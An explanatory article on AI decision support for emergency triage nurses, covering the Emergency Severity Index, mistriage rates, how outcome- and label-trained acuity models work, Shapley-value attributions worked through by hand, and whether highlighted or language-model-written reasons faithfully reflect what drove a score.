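# Showing triage nurses the findings behind an AI acuity score

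## Emergency triage and the AI second check

In emergency department triage, a nurse usually sorts patients by urgency within a few minutes of their arrival. This determines who sees a doctor at once and who waits. Some departments now give the nurse software that uses the triage record to recommend an urgency level and lists the findings behind the recommendation, such as a fast pulse, a low oxygen reading or a history of heart failure. When the software is used as a second check, it reviews the nurse's judgment, but the nurse makes the decision. The listed findings let the nurse consider the reasons for a recommendation rather than just accept or reject it.

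### At the triage desk

A triage nurse asks what brought the patient in, looks at breathing, skin and pulse, measures the vital signs and assigns an acuity level. The conditions are often poor. In *Assessments Under Pressure*, a 2024 interview study with 11 triage nurses across the United Kingdom, nurses said crowding and short staffing led them to cut assessments short, and several worried about missing cues. Nurses also have little time to go through old records. AHRQ's *Machine Learning to Improve Patient Triage in the Emergency Department*, a project description from the US health-research agency, lists existing illnesses, medications and earlier hospital stays as information that affects urgency but that nurses cannot always look up.

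According to the Emergency Nurses Association's *Emergency Severity Index Handbook* (2023), 94% of US emergency departments use a five-level scale called the Emergency Severity Index (ESI). The nurse works through four decision points in order. At point A, a patient who needs an immediate lifesaving intervention, such as help with breathing or epinephrine for a severe allergic reaction, gets level 1. At point B, a patient who is in a high-risk situation, is newly confused, or is in severe pain or distress gets level 2. For everyone else, the nurse predicts at point C how many types of resource the visit will use. Any number of blood and urine tests counts as one resource, and so does any number of X-rays, but an X-ray and a CT scan count as two. No resources means level 5, one means level 4, and two or more means level 3.

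At point D, the nurse checks that last decision by looking at the vital signs again. For an adult, a heart rate above 100, a respiratory rate above 20 or an oxygen saturation below 92% is a reason to reassess and consider level 2. These are "high-risk vital signs" in the current handbook and were "danger-zone vital signs" in earlier editions, a term many nurses still use.

One of the handbook's cases shows how much judgment is still needed after the thresholds are applied. A 72-year-old woman with advanced chronic obstructive pulmonary disease (COPD) arrives on her usual oxygen. She has an infected cat bite on her left hand, which is red, tender and swollen. Her temperature is 37.5°C, her heart rate 105, her respiratory rate 24 and her oxygen saturation 91%, and she says she has no trouble breathing. She needs no lifesaving intervention, and nothing about her is plainly high-risk at point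 B. She will need blood tests and intravenous antibiotics, which count as two resources and put her at level 3.

At point D, three of her vital signs cross the thresholds. The oxygen reading means little, because her usual level at home is 90 to 91%. The handbook puts her at level 2 because the bite could be causing sepsis, a dangerous whole-body reaction to infection, and the steroids she inhales every day may be muting its usual signs. A nurse could easily attribute the fast pulse and fast breathing to her lungs as well, and would then leave her at level 3.

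This boundary between levels 2 and 3 matters a great deal because staff see high-acuity patients within minutes, while level 3 patients face long and uncertain waits. ACEP Now (2023), a magazine for emergency physicians, estimates that 50 to 70% of all patients are assigned to level 3. The Emergency Nurses Association says nurses are about 43% accurate at decision point B, but that figure deserves some caution because it comes from a 2021 paper by Ivanov and colleagues on KATE, a commercial acuity model.

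### How often the level is wrong

Undertriage means giving a patient a less urgent level than the condition warrants, and overtriage means giving a more urgent one. To count either, someone has to decide which level the condition warranted, and published rates vary with that decision.

*Evaluation of Version 4 of the Emergency Severity Index* (Sax, Warton and colleagues, 2023) has the largest count of triage errors, covering 5.3 million adult visits to 21 Kaiser Permanente emergency departments in northern California between 2016 and 2020. The researchers wrote a rule that compares the nurse's level with what happened afterwards. A level 3 patient counts as undertriaged if staff went on to give a critical treatment, such as a ventilator. A level 2 or 3 patient counts as overtriaged if the visit used fewer than two types of resource. By this rule, nurses gave just under a third of patients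 the wrong level, undertriaging 3.3% and overtriaging 28.9%.

The 3.3% is a share of all patients who arrived, so it is less useful for judging a second check than the rate among patients who turned out to need a critical treatment. Nurses had assigned only 65.9% of those patients to level 1 or 2, which left roughly one in three waiting at level 3 or below.

The overtriage figure is less reliable. ESI assigns level 2 to an actively suicidal patient and to a health worker with a fresh needle-stick injury, but either might use few resources during the visit. The rule would then count the correct level as overtriage. Sax and colleagues acknowledge that distress and psychosocial complexity are hard to capture from electronic records. The rule also depends on what happened after triage, which the nurse could not have known. All of these figures describe version 4 of the ESI, which the nurses'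 association replaced in 2023.

Later counts point the same way, with some groups faring worse:

- **Children.** MDedge's *How Common Is Pediatric Emergency Mistriage?* reports on more than a million children's visits in a northern California health system, where nurses assigned the correct level in 34.1%, overtriaged 58.5% and undertriaged 7.4%.
- **Children with behavioral health symptoms.** At 15 US departments, according to HealthDay (2026), the shares were 57.1% overtriaged and 8.5% undertriaged.
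- **People aged 80 and over.** Nguyen (2026), in *Age Differences in the Discrimination and Level‐Specific Risk of Emergency Severity Index*, studied 418,025 stays at one US academic center. The oldest patients had nearly twice the risk of death or early intensive care that the same ESI levels carried at ages 18 to 64.

Sax, Warton and colleagues (2026) found in *Association Between Emergency Department Undertriage or Overtriage With Timeliness of Care* that, on average, undertriaged high-acuity patients received care 8 minutes later than similar patients assigned the right level. Overtriaged low-acuity patients stayed in the department an average of 42 minutes longer than they otherwise might have.

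Averages hide the dangerous cases, though. In *Emergency Department Triage Accuracy and Delays in Care for High-Risk Conditions*, Sax, Warton and colleagues (2025) estimated that nurses had undertriaged 36.7% of 5,929 patients with bleeding around the brain, a tear in the aorta or a major heart attack. Undertriaged patients with a torn aorta waited about 9 minutes longer for a scan order and spent 64 minutes longer in the department. For heart attacks, undertriage made almost no difference to the timing of the first tests, because the departments had a standing protocol for triage nurses to obtain a rapid electrocardiogram, which worked whatever the triage level. A buyer might conclude that a fixed rule for one dangerous condition can sometimes help more than a better acuity score.

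### What the model takes in and puts out

An acuity model uses information the nurse already collects. In *AI-Based Triage Decision Support*, Levin, Steinhart and colleagues (2026), some of whom work for the maker of the commercial tool TriageGO, describe that tool's design, which is typical. TriageGO uses the patient's age, sex, means of arrival, vital signs, main complaint and active medical problems. From these it estimates the probability that the patient will die in hospital or need intensive care, the probability of emergency surgery, and the probability of admission. If the probability of intensive care, death or surgery passes a set threshold, the tool recommends level 1 or 2. Otherwise it uses the probability of admission to choose level 3, 4 or 5. The screen shows the recommended level and a short explanation in plain language, which the software derives from Shapley values, a way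 of dividing the score among the inputs.

A model of this kind is outcome-trained, meaning its developers fitted it to what later happened to past patients. Raita, Goto and colleagues (2019) built and tested four such models with 135,470 adult visits from a US national survey in *Emergency department triage prediction of clinical outcomes using machine learning models*. They measured how well each method ranked patients by risk, on a scale where 0.5 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect. For intensive care or death, their best model scored 0.86, compared with 0.74 for the ESI level alone. It also identified 80% of the patients who had that outcome, compared with 50% for the ESI level.

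But only 2.1% of the patients went to intensive care or died. Among those the model flagged, the figure was about six in every hundred. Those results are from 2019, and developers have since put outcome-trained tools into working departments, but these outcomes are still rare, so a nurse with this kind of second check will see many flags on patients who turn out fine. The nurse needs some way to tell which flags deserve action.

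The alternative is a label-trained model, which developers fit to the acuity levels that people assigned. *Interpretable Machine Learning for Emergency Department Triage* (2026) describes one that was built on data from 133,198 patients and predicts levels on the Korean triage scale. KATE likewise predicts ESI levels.

The two kinds of model make different mistakes. A patient with a severe allergic reaction needs epinephrine at once, and the Emergency Nurses Association classes such a patient as level 1, however likely they are to go home the same day. A model trained only on admission, intensive care and death may assign a less urgent level, since most patients like this one in its training data did well because they were treated quickly.

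A label-trained model can avoid that mistake because the nurses in its training data did not make it, but the model also learns their other habits. In the Kaiser Permanente data, Sax and colleagues found that Black patients had an 18.5% higher relative risk of undertriage than White patients after adjustment for other factors, and a model fitted to those levels would tend to reproduce the gap. Developers can instead have experts review the training levels, which should remove some of the noise, though experts also overlook things.

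An AI score is a weaker second check on the nurse if its inputs include the nurse's own acuity level, because if the nurse undertriages a patient, that error is already in the data the model uses. The model in *Comparing Machine Learning and Nurse Predictions for Hospital Admissions* (2025) uses the ESI level the nurse has just assigned, which is reasonable for forecasting beds.

### Two reasons to show reasons

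Suppose the software recommends level 2 for a patient whom the nurse has put at level 3, and the screen highlights "oxygen saturation 91%", meaning it shows this finding as a reason for the score. The nurse may have typed the value in during an interruption without taking it in. Seeing it now, the nurse moves the patient to level 2. Or the nurse may remember that the patient's fingers were ice cold, measure again on a warm hand and get 97%. The first reading was then wrong, and the nurse can set the recommendation aside.

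Displaying the findings behind an acuity score can help a nurse notice a finding they missed or an error in the model. People who argue for explanations often fail to distinguish these two uses, but the display has to meet different requirements for each.

A highlight helps a nurse catch a missed finding only if the finding is clinically important and the nurse has not already weighed it. It hardly matters whether the finding affected the AI's score, since a simple rule that turns every oxygen saturation below 92% red would catch such findings without a model. The most useful findings to highlight are probably facts buried in the patient's record. Sax and colleagues found that about 12,000 undertriaged level 3 patients had needed concentrated dextrose, a treatment for dangerously low blood sugar, and that more than half of them were taking insulin or a sulfonylurea, a diabetes drug that can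 also lower blood sugar too far. They suggest flagging such medications to the triage nurse.

To help a nurse catch a model error, a highlight has to be faithful, meaning that it correctly reports what influenced the model's score, even if it looks odd. A designer who quietly filters out odd highlights may produce a tidier list of clinical reminders, but this also removes evidence that the model is wrong. A faithful list such as "age 81, arrived by ambulance, abdominal pain" lets the nurse inspect the model but adds nothing to what the nurse already knew. No display can highlight findings that nobody recorded, such as a patient's gray, sweating face.

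The score can be right or wrong, and the highlights can be sound or unsound as clinical reasons, so the nurse can see four combinations. In the examples below, the patients and correct levels come from the handbook, but the displays are hypothetical.

| Score | Highlights | Patient | Correct level | Display |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Sound | Age 57, cough for days, temperature 38.5°C, respiratory rate 26, oxygen saturation 90% | 2 | Level 2: oxygen saturation 90%, respiratory rate 26 |
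| Right | Unsound | Age 72, COPD, infected cat bite, oxygen saturation at its usual 91% | 2 | Level 2: oxygen saturation 91%, COPD |
| Wrong | Sound | Age 34, abdominal pain and vomiting, heart rate 102, other vital signs normal | 3 | Level 2: heart rate 102, abdominal pain |
| Wrong | Unsound | Age 28, abdominal pain, last period 8 weeks ago, heart rate 120, blood pressure 92/50 | 2 | Level 3: age 28, temperature 36.7°C |

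The patient with the cough is the easy case because the reasons and the acuity level support each other. For the woman with the cat bite, a nurse who knows that 91% is normal for her will rightly dismiss the highlighted reading, but may also dismiss a correct acuity level.

The error in the 34-year-old's case is harder to catch than it looks. Her heart rate of 102 is above the ESI limit and abdominal pain is a reasonable concern, so a nurse who checks each highlighted finding will find nothing wrong. The mistake is in how much weight the model gave these findings, and a list of findings does not show whether that weight was sensible.

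The 28-year-old may be bleeding internally from a ruptured ectopic pregnancy, a pregnancy outside the womb. Her age and normal temperature are accurate but misleading highlights, because they draw attention away from her pulse, her blood pressure and the date of her last period. An irrelevant highlight, such as the day of the week, would have no bearing on her urgency. If the display is faithful, an alert nurse could still take her age and temperature as a warning that the model rated a patient with a pulse of 120 as stable because she is young and has no fever. That inference fails if the display is unfaithful and something else produced the score.

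## Working out which findings drove the score

Whether a highlighted finding actually drove the score depends on how the software chose it. If the score is simple enough, the reasons can be read directly from the calculation. With a more complex model, a separate program estimates the reasons afterwards, or a language model writes them out as sentences, and the stated reasons may not match what produced the score.

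### Scores that carry their own reasons

The simplest finding to highlight is one that triggers a rule. If the software prompts the nurse to reconsider level 3 whenever an adult's heart rate is above 100, then "heart rate 105" is the whole reason. With a point score, the reasons are all the findings that added points to the total. NEWS2, which British hospitals use to spot deteriorating patients, gives each vital sign up to 3 points, then adds 2 for a patient on oxygen and 3 for one who is newly confused or not fully alert.

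The woman with the infected cat bite scores 8 on NEWS2 before her blood pressure is counted: 1 point for a heart rate of 105, 2 for a respiratory rate of 24, 3 for an oxygen saturation of 91% and 2 for being on oxygen. NEWS2 has a second oxygen scale for patients whose failing lungs retain carbon dioxide, and on that scale a saturation of 91% adds no points. If a clinician has confirmed that she belongs on it, her total drops to 5. The nurse can see how many points each finding added and why the total changed.

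Such simplicity may not reduce accuracy much. Wu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Development and internal validation of triage-stage prediction models for short-term critical outcomes*, predicted which patients at a Chinese hospital would die, need intensive care or need other critical treatment within 72 hours of triage. In 553 patients, NEWS2 scored 0.776 out of 1 for ranking patients by risk. XGBoost, a method that adds up many small decision trees, scored 0.828. Logistic regression scored 0.813, and the difference between it and XGBoost could easily be due to chance. Logistic regression multiplies each finding by a weight, adds the results and converts the total into a probability, so anyone with the weights can work out what each finding contributed.

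All of these patients went on to observation or hospital care, so the figures may not hold for everyone who comes to triage. Even so, a buyer could reasonably ask a vendor how much accuracy the complex model adds over a readable one.

The trade-off behind the Korean model in *Interpretable Machine Learning for Emergency Department Triage* is more doubtful. Its developers had an XGBoost model that matched the assigned level in 67.4% of visits, but preferred a random forest that matched it in 61.0%, because they considered the forest easier for clinicians to understand. A random forest takes a vote among many decision trees. A nurse could follow one tree, but hardly a whole forest, and the techniques the developers used to examine the forest work just as well on XGBoost.

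### Shapley values by hand

In most acuity models, the effect of one finding depends on the others. A fast pulse may add little to the score by itself but a lot when oxygen is low, so there is no single amount that the pulse adds. Shapley values, which come from a game theory method for dividing a team's winnings among its players, give each finding an average effect. To calculate them, the software adds the findings one at a time, records how much each one changes the score, and averages those changes over every possible order.

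Suppose a model predicts a patient's risk of needing intensive care from heart rate, oxygen saturation and age. All the numbers here are invented.

| Findings the model has | Predicted risk (%) |
|---|---|
| None | 4 |
| Heart rate | 8 |
| Oxygen | 10 |
| Age | 6 |
| Heart rate and oxygen | 22 |
| Heart rate and age | 12 |
| Oxygen and age | 14 |
| All three | 30 |

If heart rate arrives first, it moves the risk from 4 to 8 and so adds 4 points. If it arrives after oxygen, it moves the risk from 10 to 22 and adds 12. Three findings can arrive in six orders:

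| Order of arrival | Heart rate adds | Oxygen adds | Age adds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heart rate, oxygen, age | 4 | 14 | 8 |
| Heart rate, age, oxygen | 4 | 18 | 4 |
| Oxygen, heart rate, age | 12 | 6 | 8 |
| Oxygen, age, heart rate | 16 | 6 | 4 |
| Age, heart rate, oxygen | 6 | 18 | 2 |
| Age, oxygen, heart rate | 16 | 8 | 2 |
| **Average** | **9.7** | **11.7** | **4.7** |

The averages are the attributions. Before rounding they sum to exactly 26, the distance from the starting risk of 4 to the final risk of 30. The general formula gives the same result without listing the orders:

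$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \subseteq N \setminus \{i\}} \frac{|S|!\,(n-|S|-1)!}{n!}\,\bigl[v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S)\bigr]$$

Here *i* is the finding of interest, *N* is the full set of *n* findings, and *S* is any set of findings without *i*. |*S*| is the number of findings in *S*, and *v*(*S*) is the risk the model predicts from only the findings in *S*. The fraction is the share of orders in which exactly the findings in *S* come before *i*. For heart rate, the sum is ⅓ × 4 + ⅙ × 12 + ⅙ × 6 + ⅓ × 16, which is 9.7.

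Striking out the oxygen reading lowers the risk from 30 to 12, a fall of 18 points, but a nurse who sees "oxygen saturation +11.7" could easily expect a fall of only 11.7 if the reading turned out to be wrong. The figures differ because heart rate and oxygen raise the risk by 18 points together, though only by 4 and 6 separately, and the Shapley calculation splits the extra 8 between them. A ranked list of findings doesn't show that the combination mattered.

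*We Need Explanation Cards to Connect Explanation Algorithms to the Real World* (2026) proposes showing doctors each finding's Shapley value alongside how far the prediction could move if that finding changed. In one of its examples, that range is so wide that the Shapley values don't show how the prediction behaves. A box for entering a new reading and seeing the new score may be most useful to a nurse who doubts the original reading.

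### What "unknown" means to the software

Three findings make eight combinations, but real models have many more inputs. *A Global and Local SHAP-Driven Interpretable Framework for Early Hospital Admission Prediction* (Brown, Marostica and colleagues, 2026) predicted admission at three Mayo Clinic emergency departments from 23 inputs, which make about 8.4 million combinations per patient. For models built from decision trees, a program called TreeExplainer uses the tree structure to compute exact Shapley values quickly. For neural networks, developers often use Kernel SHAP, which tries a sample of the combinations and estimates the rest.

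Estimates of this kind can vary from run to run. *Explanation Multiplicity in SHAP* (2026) reports repeated Kernel SHAP runs on the same cases. For a neural network on a diabetes dataset, the same input ranked first in about 96 to 97% of runs. On a consumer-credit dataset, two runs ranked different inputs first 42.9% of the time when the software drew its comparison cases at random. A hospital can check which of these results its own model resembles by running the explanation twice on the same cases.

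The comparison cases matter because a model usually cannot run without a heart rate. To estimate the risk without one, the software typically substitutes heart rates from other patients and averages the predictions. Those patients form the baseline, and every attribution measures a difference from that baseline. *Explainable Machine Learning in Healthcare* (2026), a guide for clinical researchers, cautions that the "average" patient in the data may not resemble any typical clinical case.

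Changing the baseline can change which findings are listed. In an invented model that adds 0.1 points of risk per year of age, an 81-year-old woman's age contributes 3.1 points against a baseline of patients with an average age of 50, but only 0.1 against a baseline of 80-year-olds. Both numbers are correct, but the first explains why she scores higher than most people in the waiting room. The second explains why she scores higher than other people her age, which is probably closer to what the nurse wants to know.

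A baseline of other patients also explains why some normal readings are highlighted. In one example from Brown and colleagues, the model gave a 79-year-old with shortness of breath an 85% chance of admission, and the leading findings included an oxygen saturation of 89% and a diastolic blood pressure of 66. The oxygen reading would worry any nurse, but the diastolic pressure is normal. It counted toward admission because it is lower than the median of 78 among patients who went home.

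In another example, the leading findings for a 97-year-old included a respiratory rate of 16, which the caption describes as elevated although it is well within the normal range. In the test year, the median rate was 16 among admitted patients and 18 among those who went home. Perhaps nurses at these hospitals tend to write down 18 for people who look well and count more carefully when someone looks ill. If so, the attribution is faithful, but a nurse who sees "respiratory rate 16" would be unlikely to guess that the model is using a charting habit.

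### Missing values that look normal

Developers often fill in a missing vital sign with the median, as the Korean team did. This is a reasonable way to get a model to run, but it becomes a problem when the display presents the filled-in number as a finding. Suppose nobody counted a confused patient's breaths and the software entered 18. The screen might then list "respiratory rate 18" among the reasons for a less urgent level and falsely reassure the nurse.

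Some tree models can handle missing values without having them filled in. In the three-site Mayo data, XGBoost scored 0.848 for ranking patients when the developers left the gaps alone and 0.837 when they filled them with medians. Leaving the gaps also lets the screen show "respiratory rate not recorded", which a nurse can act on. But the absence then becomes an input, and its meaning may vary. Staff may skip a measurement because the patient has a sprained finger, or because they are wheeling the patient straight into the resuscitation room.

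A recorded zero can have the same problem. Pain score was the most influential input in the Korean model, and its developers take this as a sign that the model follows clinical logic. But the median pain score was 0 at levels 1 and 2, 4 at level 3 and 0 at level 5. Many of the sickest patients presumably could not rate their pain, so a highlight of "pain score 0" could mean that the patient is comfortable or unconscious.

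The Korean ranking would not help a nurse understand an individual patient's score. The developers used permutation importance, which shuffles one input across all the patients and measures how much worse the model performs, so it gives a single ranking for the whole model. The model also did not use oxygen saturation as an input, so no method could have highlighted a low reading.

### When two methods give different reasons

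Vital signs tend to move together. A patient who is bleeding usually has a fast pulse and, later, low blood pressure, and a model can often get most of the relevant information from either one. In another invented case, the starting risk is 4%. Pulse or blood pressure alone raises it by 10 points, and the two together also raise it by 10, because the second adds nothing new. Age adds 6 points whatever else is known, so the final risk is 20%.

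| How the software measures a finding | Pulse | Blood pressure | Age |
|---|---|---|---|
| Give the model that finding alone | 10 | 10 | 6 |
| Average over all orders (Shapley) | 5 | 5 | 6 |
| Take that finding away from the full set | 0 | 0 | 6 |

A screen with room to highlight only one finding would show pulse or blood pressure under the first method and the patient's age under the other two. All three methods correctly describe the same model and patient. Combining pulse and blood pressure into one finding, "circulation", would give that finding 10 points in every row, ahead of age.

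Researchers call this the disagreement problem, after *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning* (2022), which compared six explanation methods on four datasets and found that they often disagreed. The closest clinical test is from hospital wards, not triage. *Evaluation of Popular XAI Applied to Clinical Prediction Models* (Brankovic, Cook and colleagues, 2023) compared explanations of models that predict whether an adult inpatient will trigger a deterioration alert within eight hours. The explanations agreed on the top finding 84% of the time, on the top two 20% of the time, and on the top three less than 3% of the time.

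Those figures probably overstate how much the methods themselves conflict, because Brankovic and colleagues also compared explanations of different models, and two models can use different findings. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) argues that disagreement between methods is informative only when they use the same baseline and the same definition of a missing input. Otherwise they compute different quantities, which need not match. The ward researchers' clinical adviser also thought that the exact order of vital signs mattered little, because different sets of them can describe the same deterioration. That is fair, but showing three findings in order encourages the nurse to take the order seriously.

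In the ward study, the hospital's system had recorded which measurement set off each alert, so the explanations could be checked against the actual triggers, which is rarely possible. For correctly predicted alerts, the top finding matched the recorded trigger in 48% of cases for an XGBoost model with SHAP and 69% for a neural network with SHAP. Much of the shortfall came from length of stay, which was the top finding in 37% of the XGBoost cases. When such cases were left out, the match rose to between 75 and 80%. The XGBoost model may really have relied on length of stay. If so, the explanations that ranked it first were faithful to the model even though they didn't match the trigger, but they were of little use at the bedside.

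Correlated inputs can also change rank when a hospital retrains its model. In heart-disease data from the Framingham study, *Bootstrapping-based Regularisation for Reducing Individual Prediction Instability in Clinical Risk Prediction Models* (2026) found that systolic and diastolic blood pressure ranked as the two most important inputs in one model and near the bottom in others built from resampled versions of the same data. Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads (2026) proved in *The Attribution Impossibility* that when inputs are strongly correlated, no ranking can simultaneously reflect the model, stay the same after retraining and put every input in order. They found unstable rankings in 68% of 77 public datasets.

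Their remedy is to train at least 25 models, average the attributions and report ties where the order is unstable. Their proof concerns a model's overall ranking of its inputs, not the list for one patient, but the practical warning also applies to that list. If the hospital runs only one of those models at the triage desk, the averaged list doesn't describe the model that produced the score.

### When the nurse is one of the inputs

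In the three-site Mayo model, the ESI level the nurse had just assigned was the most influential input. In one published example, the model gave a 19-year-old with back pain a 2.7% chance of admission, and the leading reasons were the patient's age, the back pain and ESI level 3. The prediction was correct. But if the nurse had undertriaged the patient, the display would have listed the mistaken ESI level as a reason for the low risk, giving the nurse false reassurance about that level.

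Removing the nurse's level can have little effect on performance. Wu and colleagues' model also included it, and it had the third-largest average attribution. When they refitted the model without it, the ranking score fell from 0.828 to 0.817, and the share of critical patients the model caught barely changed. The vital signs evidently carried most of the same information. As with pulse and blood pressure, a large attribution does not mean the model needs that input. For a second check, a more independent opinion seems worth the 0.011 drop, though this result comes from a single hospital and a small number of critical outcomes.

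The nurse's judgment can also affect the score in other ways. Brown and colleagues note that complaint category and means of arrival may reflect how worried the triage nurse was. In the ward study, the number of vital signs recorded was a leading input, and staff presumably measure more often when they are concerned. The Korean model did not take triage level as an input, but it was trained on assigned triage levels, so its highlights show which findings were associated with being given an urgent level. That overlaps with being in danger but is not the same.

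Other inputs have nothing to do with the patient. *Does Provider Identity at Triage Improve Machine Learning Prediction of Hospital Admission?* (Brown, Marostica and Martini, 2026) tested whether it helps to tell the model which clinician will treat the patient. This seemed plausible because admission rates ranged from 24.3% to 39.9% among the 44 busiest clinicians at one Mayo Clinic department. But adding the clinician's identity barely changed the best model's ranking score, which went from 0.8906 to 0.8911.

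That result is convenient for display designers, because it gives them no reason to include an input that could appear on the screen as "assigned to Dr. Smith". The three-site model does include the hospital the patient came to. This may improve a bed forecast, since hospitals admit at different rates, but highlighting it at triage would not help the nurse. Hiding it from the screen would make the list less faithful to the model, so it is better to leave such inputs out of the model. A buyer can ask for the full list of inputs before seeing any highlights.

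### A reason for the score is not a cause of illness

An attribution describes how the model uses a finding, which may have little to do with what is making the patient ill. Arriving by ambulance raises many models' scores, but the way a patient travels doesn't change how ill they are. The same is true of medical findings. Chronic lung disease or asthma was slightly more common among the Mayo patients who went home (16.5%) than among those whom doctors admitted (14.2%), perhaps because many people with asthma are young and recover after treatment. A model could reasonably learn from this to count lung disease slightly against admission. A nurse who read "COPD: lowers risk" as a medical claim would be badly misled.

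Treatment creates a similar problem. An outcome-trained model may underrate the patient with the severe allergic reaction, and a faithful display would then list "allergic reaction" as a reason for a less urgent level. The display would describe the model correctly, but a nurse who followed it could deprive the patient of the treatment that made past outcomes good.

For these reasons, the on-screen wording "raised the score" is accurate, but "risk factor" and "cause" are claims about the patient that the calculation cannot support.

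### Words in the triage note

Some models also process the free text that the nurse types. *Explainable AI-Assisted Triage in Emergency Departments Using Multi-Modal Clinical Data* (Menon and Fouad, 2025) combined assessment notes with vital signs and the nurse's assigned score to predict expert-reviewed levels. When a model uses text, the software can highlight individual words. It usually removes each word, runs the model again and measures how far the score moves, much as the Shapley calculation does with a vital sign.

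Words depend on each other far more than vital signs do. If a note reads "denies chest pain", removing "denies" makes a reassuring statement alarming, and the software may well highlight "chest pain" because those words strongly affect the score in other notes. The nurse then sees a symptom the patient does not have presented as a reason for urgency. Removing words also leaves broken sentences unlike any in the training data, so the model's response to them may not show much about how it handles whole sentences. Highlighting phrases with their negations included avoids the worst of these problems.

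Even with better methods, word highlights can only point to what the nurse has just written. They can show that the model gave weight to a detail she mentioned in passing, such as a recent long flight. But if she wrote "anxious, hyperventilating" about a patient with a clot in the lungs, the highlights may only show her the impression she already had.

### Reasons written by a language model

A language model can explain its score in ordinary sentences, which are easier to follow than a bar chart. In *Multi-Evidence Clinical Reasoning With Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Emergency Triage*, Wong and Wong (2026) used the general-purpose model DeepSeek-V3 to build such a system for Hong Kong's five-level triage scale. The system first summarizes the triage note. It then selects up to two relevant sections of the official triage guideline, predicts which specialty will treat the patient, and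 searches 3,000 past visits for similar patients of about the same age. It proposes three triage levels, one based on the patient's immediate risk, one on the guideline and one on the past cases. It then reconciles them and writes an explanation of which carried the most weight. The process takes about a minute.

On 236 real triage records, the system matched the level senior triage nurses had agreed on 80.2% of the time, compared with 54.2% for the same language model without the guideline and past cases. Of 130 patients who turned out to need substantial treatment or a hospital bed, the system placed 124 in the three most urgent levels, while the nurses on duty had placed 117 there. It kept other patients out of those levels about as well as the nurses did.

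The nurse can catch a wrong citation by opening the retrieved guideline section and checking whether it applies to this patient. The past cases deserve more suspicion because nobody reviewed their acuity levels for accuracy. If nurses at the hospital habitually undertriage a certain kind of patient, the system may present those errors as precedent.

The nurse cannot tell whether the cited material decided the level. Wong and Wong ran the system with each source removed and found that the guideline helped most with the most critical patients, while the past cases helped most at levels 3 and 4. Across many patients, then, the sources clearly affect the result. For a single patient, however, the written explanation could cite the guideline as decisive when the model would have assigned the same level without it. The study did not evaluate the explanations.

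A language model generates its explanation the same way it generates any other text, one piece at a time, according to what is likely to come next. Nothing in that process requires the explanation to describe the computation behind the acuity level. If the model generates the level first, it bases the explanation on a level it has already chosen. If it generates the explanation first, the explanation may well influence the level, but the model may already have been likely to choose that level because of something the explanation leaves out, such as the patient's age.

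A convincing explanation is also weak evidence of which findings drove the score. *TRIAGE* (2026), a system that predicts deaths in intensive care, created training material by having a language model write one rationale for each possible outcome of the same patient. If a model can produce rationales for both survival and death from the same measurements, it can presumably do so for both acuity level 2 and level 3.

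In *Right Answer, Wrong Reason*, Bolla, Purkayastha and Nandi (2026) tested whether the clinical concepts a language model cites affect its answer. They gave six models 150 medical exam questions and had each model list the concepts behind its answer. Then they removed those concepts from the question one at a time and asked again. The answer changed for only 23.3% of the concepts, and for 19.2% of those that were symptoms. Pairs of models gave the same answer 81% of the time but shared only about 9% of their cited concepts.

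The 23.3% should not be read as the share of honest reasons, because the experiment removed only one concept at a time. As the bottom row of the pulse and blood pressure table shows, two findings that both matter can each score zero because the other is still there. A well-written exam question usually contains several clues to the same diagnosis. This might also explain why Bolla and colleagues found that removing a concept changed correct answers less often than wrong ones, which they regard as a paradox. On the other hand, some of the changes may be noise, since the models did not always give the same answer to the same question. The experiment also tested small or older models on exam questions, not triage decisions. Still, it shows that a nurse cannot assume the level would change if a cited symptom turned out to be wrong.

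In a more cautious design, a conventional model produces the score, SHAP produces the attributions, and the language model only puts them into a sentence. The sentence has every weakness of the attributions, including their dependence on the choice of baseline and the way they split credit between related vital signs. But a tester can check the sentence against the attributions, which is impossible when the system produces only a sentence.

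## Choosing what the nurse sees and when

TriageGO and KATE both give the triage nurse a second opinion, but at different times and for different patients. TriageGO recommends a level for each patient and gives reasons, and the nurse then assigns a level, which may differ. With KATE, the nurse first documents the patient and assigns a level. KATE then notifies the nurse only if the documentation and the level do not fit the patient's risk.

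### Two displays for one patient

Suppose the woman with the infected cat bite comes to a department that uses TriageGO. Models fitted to that hospital's own patients estimate her risks. According to Levin and colleagues, the recommended level appears within seconds in the nurse's usual workflow, with a sentence that puts the patient's Shapley values into words. An invented example is "Level 2 recommended because of fast breathing, fast heart rate and low oxygen."

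A nurse can read that sentence at a glance, but it leaves out how much each finding contributed and which patients served as the baseline. It also can't include information the model never received. Levin and colleagues list oxygen saturation as an input but not supplemental oxygen, so the nurse couldn't tell from "low oxygen" that 91% is this woman's usual reading on her usual oxygen.

In a department with KATE, the nurse writes up the bite, the vital signs and the lung disease, and enters level 3. If the record points to more risk than level 3 allows, KATE notifies the nurse. The level may be too low, or the nurse may have mistyped a reading, or seen something reassuring and not written it down. So the right response could be to change the level, correct the reading or add to the note. To choose, the nurse needs to know which entries led to the notification.

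### Before or after the nurse commits

Showing the recommendation first could save time, but showing it after the nurse has assessed the patient lets the nurse form an independent judgment, which is the purpose of a second check.

*To Recommend or Not to Recommend* (Mastrianni, Kim and colleagues, 2025) reviews three experiments on when to show advice, all with people who were not experts in the task. When advice came first, people with more time were better at moving away from wrong advice. When it came after they had answered, people with more time were more willing to accept it. People in a hurry seem to stick with whichever opinion came first, and triage nurses are usually in a hurry. The third experiment found that people under time pressure answered faster when the advice came first, with similar accuracy.

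Mastrianni and colleagues then ran their own experiment with 35 clinicians from six US health systems. Most were surgeons or emergency doctors, and none were triage nurses. Each clinician watched 12 simulated cases of injured children, based on real ones, and had about two minutes per case to decide whether the child needed a blood transfusion and whether they needed neurosurgery. Three cases had no AI support. In another three, a display marked abnormal values and collected the findings as a narrator reported them. In the other six, the same display also gave a risk and a recommendation for each treatment once the narrator had finished. The researchers simulated the AI to control its errors, and made 9 of the 12 recommendations correct.

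In 134 of 408 decisions, the clinician had answered and moved on before the recommendation appeared. When a correct recommendation appeared after a wrong answer, clinicians corrected their answer in 15 of 66 cases. When a wrong recommendation appeared after a correct answer, they abandoned their answer in 2 of 31 cases. Answering first seems to have made clinicians more likely to keep their answers, whether right or wrong.

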